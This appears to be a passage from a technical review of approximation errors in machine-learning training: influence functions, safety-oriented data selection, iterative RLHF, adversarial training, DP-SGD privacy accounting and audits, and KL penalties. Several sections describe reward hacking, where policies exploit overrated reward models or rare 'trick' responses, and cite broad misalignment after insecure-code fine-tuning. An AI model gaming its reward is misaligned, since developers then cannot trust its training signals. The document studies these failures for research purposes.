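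Influence functions have a mixed record with neural networks. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) found the estimates fairly accurate for small, shallow image classifiers, often wrong for deep ones, and highly imprecise on ImageNet, a very large image collection. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) returned to those experiments. It first checked the method where its convexity assumptions hold, then examined whether the usual ways of validating it are sound. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) reported poor results in most of the settings it tested.

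Part of the problem is that the usual calculation estimates a different quantity from the intended one. Because H may have no inverse, researchers replace it with the Gauss–Newton matrix, an approximation whose curvature is never negative, and add a small constant, called *damping*, to the curvature in every direction. In the two-weight example, a damping of 0.1 retains 91% of the effect in the steep direction (1/1.1) but only 9% in the flat one (0.01/0.11).

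*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) found that the damped calculation estimates how the current model would change if one adjusted its loss on an example while keeping its weights and its outputs on the training data close to what they are now. The model need not have finished training. The original question was how the model would differ if developers had retrained it without the example. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopts the 2022 interpretation for large models.

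Whether the damped version has an approximation error therefore depends on what a developer claims it measures. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes it as the exact influence on a different object, but the same number is inaccurate if a developer presents it as the effect of deleting the example.

*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven et al., 2026) tested three Hessian approximations directly by retraining small GPT-2-type models on controlled subsets of their data. The examples that the methods rated influential were relevant on average, but they didn't always have the property under study. Someone searching for the source of a harmful behaviour could therefore find relevant examples that don't show the behaviour themselves.

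*MAGIC* (2025) uses metagradients to compute influence exactly for a single training run, with the starting weights and data order fixed, and it predicts the effect of changing the data almost perfectly. Most earlier methods estimate an average over random starting points. However, *MathaMAGICal* (2026) found that whether MAGIC's predictions are valid depends on how smooth the training procedure is.

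### Selecting safer training data

Several alignment methods use bilevel optimisation, but their published tests mostly compare them with other training methods rather than with an exact hypergradient. The evidence that hypergradient errors harm alignment is therefore indirect.

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, learn which fine-tuning examples to keep. They use a penalty method with two copies of the model. One copy, θ, learns from both the weighted fine-tuning data and a set of safe responses, while the other, θ̂, learns from the weighted fine-tuning data alone. The method lowers an example's rank in proportion to

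ℓ(θ; z) − ℓ(θ̂; z)

A large positive difference means that learning the safe responses made the example harder to fit, so the two probably conflict.

Training a second copy needs more memory, so the main experiments use a simplified version that drops ℓ(θ̂; z). Shen and colleagues justify this by assuming that a large enough model could fit every fine-tuning example with almost no loss, which would require memorising every response. Otherwise, the simplified rule treats difficulty as a sign of harm. Suppose a hard but harmless example has a loss of 2.0 under both copies, and a harmful one has losses of 0.8 under θ and 0.3 under θ̂. The full rule leaves the harmless example unchanged and lowers the harmful one by 0.5. The simplified rule lowers the harmless example more, by 2.0 compared with 0.8 for the harmful one.

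The version that needs less computation still worked well. The researchers mixed 90,000 ordinary instructions with 22,000 potentially unsafe ones and kept the top 80%. GPT-4 then compared each model's answers to harmful requests with those of a model fine-tuned on everything. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, GPT-4 preferred the answers of the model trained on the selected data 69% of the time, compared with 56% for a model trained on a random 80% of the data.

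The advantage depended on how much data was kept. On a 7-billion-parameter model, keeping the best 80% improved safety by 16 to 19 percentage points, compared with 5 for a random 80%. Keeping the best 20% improved it by about 14 points, but keeping a random 20% improved it by 15, presumably because less fine-tuning does less damage. These comparisons show that the method can be useful, but they don't include the full rule, so they can't show the effect of dropping the second copy.

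*Safety at One Shot* (2026) uses a similar penalty method to search 256 harmful instructions for a single example that can restore a fine-tuned model's safety. It adds a regulariser, an extra term in the objective, to ensure strong convexity. The extra term makes the mathematics more reliable but changes the problem that the code solves.

A more accurate hypergradient would still leave some errors in data selection. *Understanding the Generalization of Bilevel Programming in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Zhou, Shu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the estimate also varies with the training and validation examples used, which can make the settings overfit the validation set. Averaging hypergradients over several ways of splitting the data reduces that variance. For a safety selector, the validation set is the collection of safe responses, so if that collection is small or narrow, even an exact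 hypergradient could lead to poor selections.

### Adjusting a reward through the policy

RLHF is easier than most bilevel problems because its inner problem has the exact solution given earlier. That solution makes the reward equal to β log(π⋆/π_ref) plus a constant for each prompt, which doesn't affect comparisons. As *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) shows for the SAIL method, a developer can therefore replace the reward with this log-ratio and train only the policy. This turns the two-level problem into an equivalent one-level problem with no inverse Hessian. The policy still generates the responses that people compare, so automatically differentiating the loss alone would miss part of the gradient, as it does with the KL penalty.

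The equivalence also assumes that the model can represent the ideal policy. *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal, 2026) uses a similar exact solution for general reinforcement learning and bounds the error when this assumption fails. The bound grows with the mismatch between the best policy the model can represent and the ideal one. How large this mismatch is for a language model remains an empirical question.

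### When the policy changes its own reward model

*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) provides the most direct test in an alignment pipeline. In iterative RLHF, developers repeatedly retrain the reward model on comparisons that include the policy's latest responses, so the policy affects its future reward model. The full gradient of the policy's objective contains the ordinary policy gradient and a *steering term*, which accounts for this effect and includes the inverse Hessian of the reward model's loss. Standard iterative RLHF omits this term.

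Gauthier and colleagues argue that the omission can lead to what they call alignment collapse, in which the policy exploits responses that the reward model overrates, and retraining on those responses reinforces the errors. In a ten-dimensional simulation with a known true utility, standard training approached the best solution and then drifted away, while training with an approximate steering term reached the best solution. Collapse was most likely when the reward model was too small to represent the true utility, and a larger reward model substantially improved standard training.

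Their approximation replaces the inverse Hessian with the identity, uses the reward model's current weights instead of its fully retrained ones, and considers only how a response affects its own score. For a reward model r trained by squared error to match a true utility U, the correction added to the reward is

−(r − U) · ‖∇r‖²

It penalises overrated responses, most heavily where retraining would change the score most. Since U is normally unknown, a second version estimates the correction from the difference between two successive reward models.

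The experiments tested both versions on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with another small language model standing in for human judges. A larger model compared answers to 817 questions designed to elicit common falsehoods. Leaving out ties, the version with access to the simulated human's preferences beat standard training in 63.2% of comparisons, and the version without access did so in 54.6%.

The larger gain is hard to attribute to the steering term, because that version used the simulated human's preferences to choose which responses to train on and standard training didn't. The other comparison is fairer, but it shows only a modest gain, with 242 wins, 201 losses and 374 ties. Neither comparison measures the error from replacing the inverse Hessian. Only the reward model's scoring head was trainable, so an exact calculation might have been feasible for this model, but the experiments did not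 include one.

Restoring the exact term might not have made the policy safer either. The outer objective is still the reward model's score, so the exact gradient favours any response that would make retraining raise the policy's scores overall. An overrated response can therefore receive a bonus if correcting its score raises the scores of the policy's other responses. The squared-error approximation leaves out those other scores and can only lower an overrated response's reward or leave it unchanged.

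## Approximations exposed by outside tests: adversarial and private training

When an exact reference run is not feasible, independently testing the protection a method was supposed to provide can still expose a bad approximation. Two older fields, adversarial training and private training, relied on such tests. Adversarial training prepares a model for hostile inputs, and researchers test it by attacking the trained model with a stronger search than the one in the training loop. Private training should keep individual records hidden, so researchers plant a record in the data and try to detect it. Both tests exposed failures that were easy to miss during training, though mostly in small image classifiers.

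### Training against the worst input

An image classifier can mislabel a picture after changes too small for a person to notice. Adversarial training therefore minimises the loss on the worst allowed version of each image:

min_θ E[ max_(|v| ≤ r) ℓ(θ; x + v, y) ]

Here x is the image, y its correct label, v the change to its pixels, and r the most that any pixel value may change. In experiments on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, r is usually 8/255, or 8 steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. As with hypergradients, one optimisation is nested inside another, but the inner one searches over inputs instead of weights.

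Finding the exact maximum is too hard for a realistic network, so engineers approximate it with gradients. The cheapest version, the *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM), takes a single step:

v = r · sign(∇_x ℓ)

This moves every pixel by the full amount r in whichever direction raises the loss at the original image. *Projected gradient descent* (PGD) takes several smaller steps, recomputes the gradient after each one, and pulls back any pixel that has gone past the limit. A ten-step attack needs ten times as many gradients as FGSM.

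*Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) compared the two on CIFAR-10, testing every model with a 50-step PGD attack from ten random starting points.

| Attack during training | Accuracy, unaltered images | Accuracy, PGD attack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255 from the original image | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12 minutes |
| One step of 8/255 from a random start | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12 minutes |
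| One step of 10/255 from a random start | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12 minutes |
| One step of 16/255 from a random start | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12 minutes |
| Seven steps | 82.5% | 50.7% | 69 minutes |

Wong and colleagues named the failure in the two zero rows *catastrophic overfitting*. Accuracy under the multi-step attack (PGD) suddenly drops to zero, while accuracy under the single-step attack (FGSM) stays high. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, recorded such a collapse at around the 23rd pass through the data. PGD accuracy fell from 40.1% to 0.0% while FGSM accuracy rose from 43.5% to 86.7%, so a developer who logged only FGSM accuracy would have thought robustness had roughly doubled.

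### How training bends the loss

A single step finds the exact maximum if the loss is linear within the allowed range. The loss was nearly linear at first, and until the collapse, the average loss that PGD found was never more than 5% above the one that FGSM found. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured linearity as the cosine similarity between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a randomly perturbed copy. It fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one pass through the data.

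An invented example shows why training might make the loss nonlinear in the attacker's change to the input. Suppose an image has one pixel, and an attacker may change it by any v between −1 and 1. Early in training the loss is 2 + v, so a single-step attack moves to v = 1 and reaches the true maximum of 3. Later the loss is 2 + 1.5 sin(πv). The gradient at v = 0 is still positive, so the attack again moves to v = 1, where the loss is now 2. The true maximum is 3.5, at v = 0.5. The computed objective has fallen from 3 to 2, while the intended one has risen from 3 to 3.5.

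Training can therefore increase the approximation error, much as a policy learns to produce responses that its reward model overrates. Someone who checked the single-step attack early in the run would have found almost nothing wrong with it.

In a tiny network with four filters, Andriushchenko and Flammarion traced the problem to one filter, an edge detector that amplified small random noise. Setting it to zero raised the gradient similarity from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not find such a filter in deep networks. Later papers describe the collapse differently. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) found that a collapsed model had almost completely lost the features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, in which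 a model learns to react to a trigger pattern.

The closest look at catastrophic overfitting as it happens is *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, November 2026). Pan saved the weights every 100 batches. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under a ten-step attack fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. Pan also tested weights along a straight line from a running average of the weights, which was still robust, to the collapsed weights. Robustness fell by 69–77% along the line, but the training loss never changed by more than 7.5%, so it did little to steer gradient descent back toward robust weights.

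Part of that flatness may come from the choice of loss. Pan's training used softened labels, which give even a perfect classifier a loss of about 1.5. Random guessing among ten classes gives 2.3, so accuracy can change a lot while this loss changes little.

### Repairs to single-step training

The random start in the table was the first popular remedy. Andriushchenko and Flammarion showed that it works mostly by making the attacks smaller, since a smaller change stays closer to the region where the loss is linear. Wong and colleagues had thought it worked by making the attacks more varied. A single step of 7/255 with no randomness did about as well as the random start (45.4% against 45.6%, with training stopped before any collapse). When Andriushchenko and Flammarion raised the allowed change from 8/255 to 10/255, the random start failed too, and accuracy under PGD was again zero. *Prior-Guided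 Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) found that even at 8/255 the random start only delayed the collapse from the 20th pass through the data to the 70th.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty when the gradients at an image and at its perturbed copy point in different directions. It prevented the collapse at every attack size they tried, but training took about three times as long as with plain FGSM.

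Another option is to keep testing during training. Wong and colleagues ran a five-step PGD attack on a single batch after each pass and stopped training when accuracy dropped. This rescued the model in the first row of the table, which then scored 38.9% under PGD, though only 71.1% on unaltered images. But the test has to be strong enough. In Pan's experiments, accuracy under a weak three-step attack rose to 86% after the collapse, so this attack missed much the same weaknesses as the single step.

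Pan's remedy resets the weights to their running average whenever accuracy under a ten-step attack falls more than 8 percentage points below its best. Pan added the reset to a modified single-step method that otherwise collapsed in half of its runs, and none of the four runs with the reset collapsed. Those four runs averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, compared with 50.49% for a multi-step method that takes about twice as long.

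The margin for error is small. With a threshold of 10 points instead of 8, the reset in one run came one pass too late, after the average had also gone bad, and the final accuracy was 7.94%. Four clean runs are also weak evidence, since Pan calculates that they are compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. The outside test failed to detect the collapse in one run, where accuracy under the ten-step attack stayed high on the validation images while robustness on the test images disappeared.

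### What epsilon promises

*Differential privacy* compares two training runs whose data differ in a single record. If D and D′ are the two datasets, the method is private with parameters ε and δ when, for every set of possible outcomes S,

P(outcome in S with D) ≤ e^ε · P(outcome in S with D′) + δ

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. In plain words, ε limits how much one person's record can change the odds of anything an observer might see. At ε = 0 the record makes no difference, at ε = 1 it can make an outcome 2.7 times as likely, and at ε = 8 about 3,000 times. The small number δ, often one in 100,000, allows for rare exceptions.

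The standard training method, DP-SGD, gets this guarantee by changing the gradient:

g = (1/b) [ Σ clip(∇ℓ_i) + noise ], where clip(u) = u · min(1, C/‖u‖)

Here b is the batch size. If a record's gradient is longer than C, clipping shortens it to length C, so no record can shift the sum by more than C. The code then adds random noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate. If C is 1, a gradient of length 20 counts no more than a gradient of length 1, and the noise helps hide each record's remaining contribution.

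The random choice of batches hides it further, because an observer doesn't know which steps used the record. The usual proof assumes *Poisson subsampling*, in which the code randomly includes or excludes each record separately at every step. This slows training because batches vary in size and the code needs random access to the whole dataset. Most code instead shuffles the data, cuts it into equal batches and goes through them in order.

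Developers who shuffle their training data often still report the ε proved for Poisson sampling, which picks each example independently. *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) traces this shortcut to the 2016 paper that introduced DP-SGD. That paper described shuffling in practice but assumed independent picks "for ease of analysis".

### Two kinds of random batch

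Chua and colleagues calculated ε under Poisson subsampling and under shuffling for a single pass of 10,000 steps, with δ at one in a million. For σ = 0.5, the Poisson proof gives an ε below 1.96, but the true value with shuffling is above 10.99. An ε of 1.96 allows a record to make an outcome about 7 times as likely, while an ε of 10.99 allows about 60,000 times. For σ = 1.3, the values are much smaller but the gap is still large, with ε below 0.031 under Poisson subsampling and above 0.26 under shuffling.

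Equal batch sizes are part of the reason shuffling protects privacy less well than Poisson subsampling. Suppose every batch has 100 records, and each record contributes −1 to the sum except a target record, which contributes +1. In the comparison dataset, a blank that contributes 0 replaces the target. Before noise is added, every shuffled batch sums to −100 except one, which sums to −98 if the target is present and −99 if it isn't. An observer can look for the odd batch and judge whether it contains the target. With Poisson subsampling, batch sizes vary with a standard deviation of about 10, which makes a difference of 1 hard to detect.

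The shortcut can err in either direction. Chua and colleagues also proved that, for large enough ε, shuffling has a smaller δ than Poisson subsampling. But a developer who reports the Poisson figure without checking has no privacy guarantee for the code that ran.

Nothing in the training log would raise suspicion, because the model learns equally well with shuffled or Poisson batches. In *Scalable DP-SGD*, Chua, Kumar and colleagues (2024) extended the analysis to several passes and found that the two gave similar accuracy at the same noise level. The advantage of shuffling had come from its incorrect accounting. Even under an optimistic version of the correct accounting, shuffling did worse than Poisson subsampling at strong privacy levels.

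They also made Poisson subsampling practical for large datasets by fixing the batch size. The code pads small batches with blanks and drops records from oversized ones. Google used this method to train *VaultGemma* (2025), a language model with a stated ε of at most 2.0 for any sequence of 1,024 tokens.

Dropping records from overfull batches is another approximation that needs its own privacy accounting. *Counting on Dummies* (Feldman, McMillan and Talwar, 2026) explains that removing a record from an overfull batch lets another take its place, so the sum can shift by two clipped gradients instead of one. The paper's remedy is to add a random number of blank records to every batch before dropping the excess. A missing record then looks like one more blank, which again limits the shift to one gradient.

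A structured sampler can be at least as private as the Poisson subsampling assumed in the proof. In *Balls-and-Bins Sampling for DP-SGD*, Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024) assign each record to a random batch on every pass, which is about as easy to program as shuffling. They found privacy similar to or better than Poisson subsampling in practical settings. In *Less Random, More Private*, Dong and Özgür (2026) studied a scheme in which each record takes part in a fixed number of steps, and found that it needed up to 9.6% less noise than Poisson subsampling. The old shortcut was wrong because the code didn't use the sampler assumed in the proof, and it has persisted despite these alternatives. In January 2026, *DP-λCGD* still described shuffling with Poisson accounting as a "common but undesirable practice".

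### How a privacy audit works

A *privacy audit* measures leakage directly. The auditor adds a known example, called a *canary*, to the training data of some runs but not others. The canary might be an image with a wrong label. After each run, the auditor computes a score, such as the model's loss on the canary, and uses it to guess whether the canary was in the data.

Let α be the rate of false alarms and β the rate of misses. Applied to the outcome "the auditor guesses that the canary was present", the definition of privacy says that 1 − β ≤ e^ε α + δ. Rearranging gives

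ε ≥ ln( (1 − β − δ) / α )

The auditor can only estimate α and β, so the calculation uses the upper ends of their confidence intervals. Suppose the auditor trains 1,000 models with the canary and 1,000 without, and detects it in 300 of the first group, with 10 false alarms in the second. The estimate of ε from the raw rates is ln(0.30/0.01), or 3.4. At 95% confidence, the upper ends are about 0.728 for misses and 0.018 for false alarms, which gives 2.7. A claim that the method had an ε of 2 would then be false, even if a proof supported it.

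The number of runs limits what an audit can prove. Even an auditor who guessed right in all 2,000 runs could establish an ε of only 5.6, because zero false alarms in 1,000 runs are still consistent with a true false-alarm rate as high as 0.4%. Establishing an ε of 11 would take at least 220,000 runs of each kind.

Audits can catch coding bugs as well as approximation errors. *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022) tested published code with a claimed ε of 0.21 and showed with 99.9999999% confidence that the claim was false. The cause was a bug in the code.

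Annamalai, Balle and colleagues audited the shuffling shortcut in *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2024). They tested 101 combinations of noise level, batch count and number of passes from two papers on private image and language models, and found a substantial gap in two-thirds of them.

| Data in the published setting | Stated ε | Audited lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small photographs | 6.24 | 6.39 |
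| Places-365, photographs of scenes | 7.53 | 13.54 |
| SST-2, text | 3.00 | 9.80 |
| MNLI, text | 3.00 | 12.73 |

These figures come from a simplified version of DP-SGD in which the attacker chooses every gradient, and doing so would ruin a real model. They disprove the stated guarantees, which are supposed to hold against any attacker, but they don't show that anyone could extract that much from the published models. Annamalai and colleagues also trained small image classifiers with an attacker who controlled only the canary's gradient and one other in each batch. With a stated ε of 1, the lower bound on ε was 3.46 for batches of 100 and 0.96 for batches of 1,000.

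When the attacker controlled only the canary's gradient, every estimate was below the stated ε, although the code had the same fault. This weaker attacker came from an earlier audit, *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023). That audit reliably caught errors in clipping and noise but, according to the paper, would probably miss faulty subsampling.

Some programs form the batches first and then shuffle only the order of the batches, which keeps neighbouring records together and leaks even more information. Annamalai and colleagues found this in 2.6% of the public code files they searched, all for non-private training. In their test, this kind of shuffling raised the audited lower bound on ε from 0.09 to 1.00, when the stated ε was 0.1.

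Training thousands of large models to audit them is impractical. One-run audits instead train a single model on a random subset of many canaries and count how many the auditor correctly identifies as included or left out. The resulting lower bounds on ε tend to be low. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) optimized its canaries for detectability, but for training with a stated ε of 8, the lower bound averaged 0.39, compared with 0.15 for random canaries. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) reports bounds close to zero for every type of canary at a stated ε of 1, and large differences between runs.

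### Bounds from above and below

A proof gives an upper bound on ε, provided that it describes the code that ran, and an audit gives a lower bound. The true value lies somewhere between the two.

With σ = 0.5, the ε for shuffling lies between 10.994 and 10.997. Chua and colleagues computed the lower bound and showed that shuffling is never less private than going through the data in a fixed order, which has an ε of 10.997. The stated 1.96 was outside this range because it was an upper bound for a different sampler. The one-run audit with optimised canaries left a much wider range, from 0.39 to 8. If the proof matches the code, the largest factor by which one record can raise the probability of an outcome is somewhere between 1.5 and 3,000. An audit result well below the stated ε therefore does not confirm the guarantee.

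Attacks on image classifiers also give one-sided bounds. The worst-case loss is at least as high as the loss on any altered image an attack finds, so accuracy under attack can only overstate true robustness. Wong and colleagues computed the exact worst-case accuracy for a small network that recognises handwritten digits. When each pixel could change only by a limited amount, the network trained with single steps was right on 97.5% of images under PGD and on 96.8% in the true worst case. For larger changes or larger networks, the exact calculation took too long, so only the accuracy under attack was available.

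Better audits narrow the gap only if a low result means low leakage. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt that it does. Modi and colleagues added a filter to DP-SGD that removes examples that look like outliers during training, as canaries usually do. The proven upper bound stayed the same and accuracy barely changed, but a broad set of existing audits gave lower bounds near zero. They conclude that either the filtered method is much more private than its proof guarantees, or the audits miss leakage that a better test would find.

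## Whether a biased approximation always makes the model worse

Some biased methods have done well in experiments. GRPO's k3 penalty trains stably despite its wrong gradient, capped importance ratios rescue runs that would otherwise collapse, and low-rank adapters preserve reasoning that full fine-tuning damages. Proving that an approximation is biased therefore doesn't prove that it makes a model worse, let alone less safe. That conclusion needs four premises:

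1. The intended objective describes the model that developers want.
2. The approximation moves the best policy away from the one that the intended objective favours.
3. Training gets close enough to the new optimum for the difference to matter.
4. The difference affects safety, and not only test scores.

### Whether the exact objective is the right one

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that even perfect training on the KL-penalised objective would leave a model with too little variety in its answers. Under the exact solution, the relative probability of two responses is

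π⋆(y₁)/π⋆(y₂) = [ π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂) ] · e^((r₁ − r₂)/β)

At β = 0.001, a reportedly common value, if the reference policy assigns two responses equal probability and one scores 0.1 higher, the ideal policy makes that response about 2.7 × 10^43 times more likely than the other. If both score the same, as two correct answers do under an automatic checker, the exponential equals 1 and the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference policy, whatever the value of β. A correct but unusual solution therefore remains less likely than a correct and common one.

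*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) seems to contradict this, but the two results are compatible. It proves that the KL-penalised optimum gives every response a nonzero probability if the reference does, and concludes that the policy can't collapse. But a probability of 10^−43 is nonzero, and no user will ever see a response that unlikely.

GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to write a random number, either 1 or 2, and rewarded both answers equally. All but one of the ordinary runs ended up with a single answer, usually 1, which the original model already preferred. The formula would keep the original ratio of 1s to 2s, so unless the original model hardly ever wrote 2, something else, such as sampling noise, must have contributed.

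Their remedy changes the reward of every response y that scores above a threshold:

r̄(y) = r(z) + β [ log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y) ]

Here z is the good response that the reference generates most often. The extra term cancels the differences between the reference's probabilities for good responses, so the ideal policy gives them all the same probability. With this change, the model produced 1 and 2 about equally often in many runs.

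Whether that is an improvement depends on how far developers trust the reward. Suppose the trick from the earlier example, which the reference uses once in 1,000 responses, earns the same reward of 1 as the honest answer. The standard objective keeps the trick at 0.1%, while the modified reward raises it to 50%. The property of the standard objective that reduces diversity also keeps rare reward hacks rare, though it protects less against common ones. According to *ARMOR* (2026), a policy can collapse onto a few "shortcut" behaviours with little increase in KL if the reference already contains them.

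Even if the intended objective is flawed, an accidental error doesn't necessarily correct it. For example, k3 in the loss follows the opposite KL, but GX-Chen and colleagues show that this penalty also leaves the ratio between equally rewarded answers unchanged. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the loss of diversity to the reward term, with the KL penalty only opposing it, so a penalty that silently has no effect could make matters worse.

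### Dropping the penalty on purpose

Some developers consider the KL penalty unnecessary. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, omits it because a model that learns to reason at length may have to move far from its starting point. The recipe also replaces the reward model, which a policy can exploit, with a rule that gives 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one. This change removes much of the risk of exploitation that the KL penalty was meant to limit.

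A 32-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 50% on AIME 2024, compared with 30% for plain GRPO. The published breakdown attributes the gain to five other changes, so it doesn't show whether dropping the penalty helped. In a more direct comparison, Shah and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on fresh samples to predict the inputs and outputs of short programs, and the run without a penalty did best.

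A working penalty can also fail to preserve what a model learns. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) compared KL penalties with replaying a model's earlier successful answers. On mathematics, the penalties limited what the model learned and still let it forget more than replay did. A fixed reference can preserve skills it already has but is less useful for skills the policy acquires later.

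Even if developers can do without the penalty, k1 in the loss may do harm by removing it silently. Readers of *DAPO* know there is no penalty, so they can monitor the drift or add another safeguard. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, replaces the uniform penalty with one that leaves incorrect responses free to change. A developer who believes that an inactive penalty is working has no reason to look for a replacement. The argument for dropping the penalty also relies on a reward that is hard to exploit, which RLHF usually lacks.

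### How close training gets to the wrong optimum

Shah and colleagues warn that following the wrong gradient "will produce undesired optima". Tang and Munos confirmed this for k3 when it is used in the loss, on a problem small enough to solve exactly. Other biases matter less. In *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed GRPO's correction for samples from slightly older weights but kept its clipping. This biases the gradient, yet training remained stable for 300 steps and the reward improved only slightly less than with the correction.

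Even a badly misplaced optimum does little harm if training stops far from it. The trick example shows how misleading a short run can be. In this version the trick earns 1 and an honest answer earns 0, with β = 0.2 and a step size of 1. If each step follows the average gradient, the policy uses the trick this often:

| Steps | Intended penalty | k3 in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.19% | 0.19% |
| 1,000 | 0.7% | 1.0% |
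| 2,000 | 13% | 80% |

A comparison after 500 steps would find no difference. The policy learns the trick slowly at first because it rarely samples it and so gets little reward from it. Stopping early is an effective safeguard here, but it fails if someone extends the run, raises the learning rate or starts from a model that uses the trick more often.

The optimum can influence a policy that hasn't reached it. GX-Chen and colleagues tested whether their modified reward would still help when training stopped early. In the number experiment, it changed the variety of answers within 500 steps.

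### Restraints that nobody chose

Approximations can also make training safer by limiting how far a policy moves. Rottman and colleagues trained Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on grade-school mathematics, using LoRA at ranks from 4 to 128. The policy's divergence from its reference grew with rank and was about ten times larger at ranks of 64 or more than at 16 or less. Removing the KL penalty hardly affected accuracy and saved 7 to 20 minutes per run on average.

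They also derived an upper bound on the divergence for a single-layer network. The bound grows with rank, but they present it as an intuition, not a guarantee for language models.

A low rank is an unreliable substitute for a penalty because developers choose the rank for other reasons, such as memory. Someone who raises it to improve learning also loosens the restraint on drift. A developer might also lose much of that restraint by using a higher learning rate at the same rank. Rottman and colleagues used 5 × 10⁻⁶ throughout, whereas LoRA often works best at about ten times the rate that suits full fine-tuning.

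A more exact method can similarly remove clipping. Every clipping ratio starts at 1, so clipping never takes effect if the code takes only one step per batch, on fresh samples.

Zhang and colleagues compared one and two steps per batch on Countdown, a number puzzle, using Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Training was stable with two steps. With one, the model improved at first, then collapsed and drifted far from its reference. A small KL penalty didn't prevent this. They then replaced clipping with a limit that doesn't depend on old samples. It ignores any response whose tokens have a geometric mean probability above about 0.86. With this limit, training with one step per batch remained stable for all 800 steps.

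The collapse came late enough that it might not have shown up in a 300-step test, and it didn't happen in every setup without clipping. Dr. GRPO stayed stable for 300 steps without clipping, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to its smaller updates.

### Whether the difference affects safety

Low-rank adapters limit how far training moves a model, but they don't determine what it learns. They protected reasoning during refusal training, but when models were trained on insecure code, they produced broad misalignment much more often than full fine-tuning did. The same approximation can therefore help or harm safety depending on the training data, and we can't predict which from a general argument about bias.

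The link between safety and errors in the KL gradient and in sampling is still an inference. A weaker restraint gives a policy more room to exploit a flawed reward, but researchers would have to measure whether the policy does so in a particular pipeline.

### Errors that cancel, add up or hide one another

Training pipelines contain several approximations at once, and the effect of one can depend on the others.

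Two errors can cancel. With fresh samples, k3 gives a wrong gradient when used in the reward and another when used in the loss, but the two add up to the correct gradient. A developer who found and removed only one of these errors would make the total gradient less accurate. Removing only the loss term would leave k3 in the reward, the setup in which Shah and colleagues' models collapsed. The errors don't cancel when the samples are stale.

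Errors that are tolerable alone can be harmful in combination. Shah and colleagues' Qwen2.5-7B trained normally on fresh samples with k1 in the loss at β = 0.05. When they trained the same model on stale samples, training became unstable with k1 in the loss or with no penalty, but stayed stable with k1 in the reward. The instability therefore seems to need both stale samples and the lack of a working penalty. However, this is not a controlled test of the combination, because the fresh and stale runs used different algorithms and penalty strengths.

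Li and colleagues ran a more controlled test by combining 8-bit rounding with outdated weights in the sampler. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) also separates rounding error from lag in the weights, and argues that token-level training is a valid approximation only when both are small.

The two gaps in log-probability add up exactly at each token, but their effects on the trained model don't add up the same way. The table shows how much Qwen3-0.6B differed after training from a model trained with an up-to-date 16-bit sampler. A value of 1 is the usual difference between two models trained with that sampler.

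| Correction | 8-bit sampler | Outdated sampler | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7 | 345 | 107 |
| TIS | 0.7 | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| Score centering | 0.8 | 31.7 | 28.1 |
| TIS with score centering | 1.1 | 2.1 | 2.6 |

Adding rounding to an outdated sampler increased the distance only in the last row, and only slightly. The lag was probably so much larger than the rounding gap that it determined the outcome. The drop from 345 to 107 without correction doesn't indicate a better model, since test accuracy was 0.2% in both cases.

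One approximation can also mask another. Rottman and colleagues trained Gemma-3-1B-it with and without a KL penalty, using either rank-16 LoRA or full fine-tuning. With LoRA, the final reward was just below 4 whether or not the penalty was used. With full fine-tuning, it was 3 with the penalty and 0 without it. A developer using rank-16 LoRA would therefore not notice that the penalty had stopped working, but training could collapse after a switch to full fine-tuning. The penalty in this test was k3 in the loss, which has a biased gradient but still prevented the collapse. The result comes from a single random seed and 300 training steps.

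Clipping may have masked training-inference mismatch in the same way. Zhang and colleagues attribute the training collapse they saw with one step per batch to the loss of clipping. But Zhong and colleagues also took one step per batch, and their runs stayed stable without clipping when the sampler matched the trainer exactly. Mismatch may therefore have caused some of the damage in Zhang and colleagues' training once clipping no longer limited its effect. The two groups used different models, tasks and algorithms, and no experiment seems to have removed clipping and mismatch separately in the same setup.

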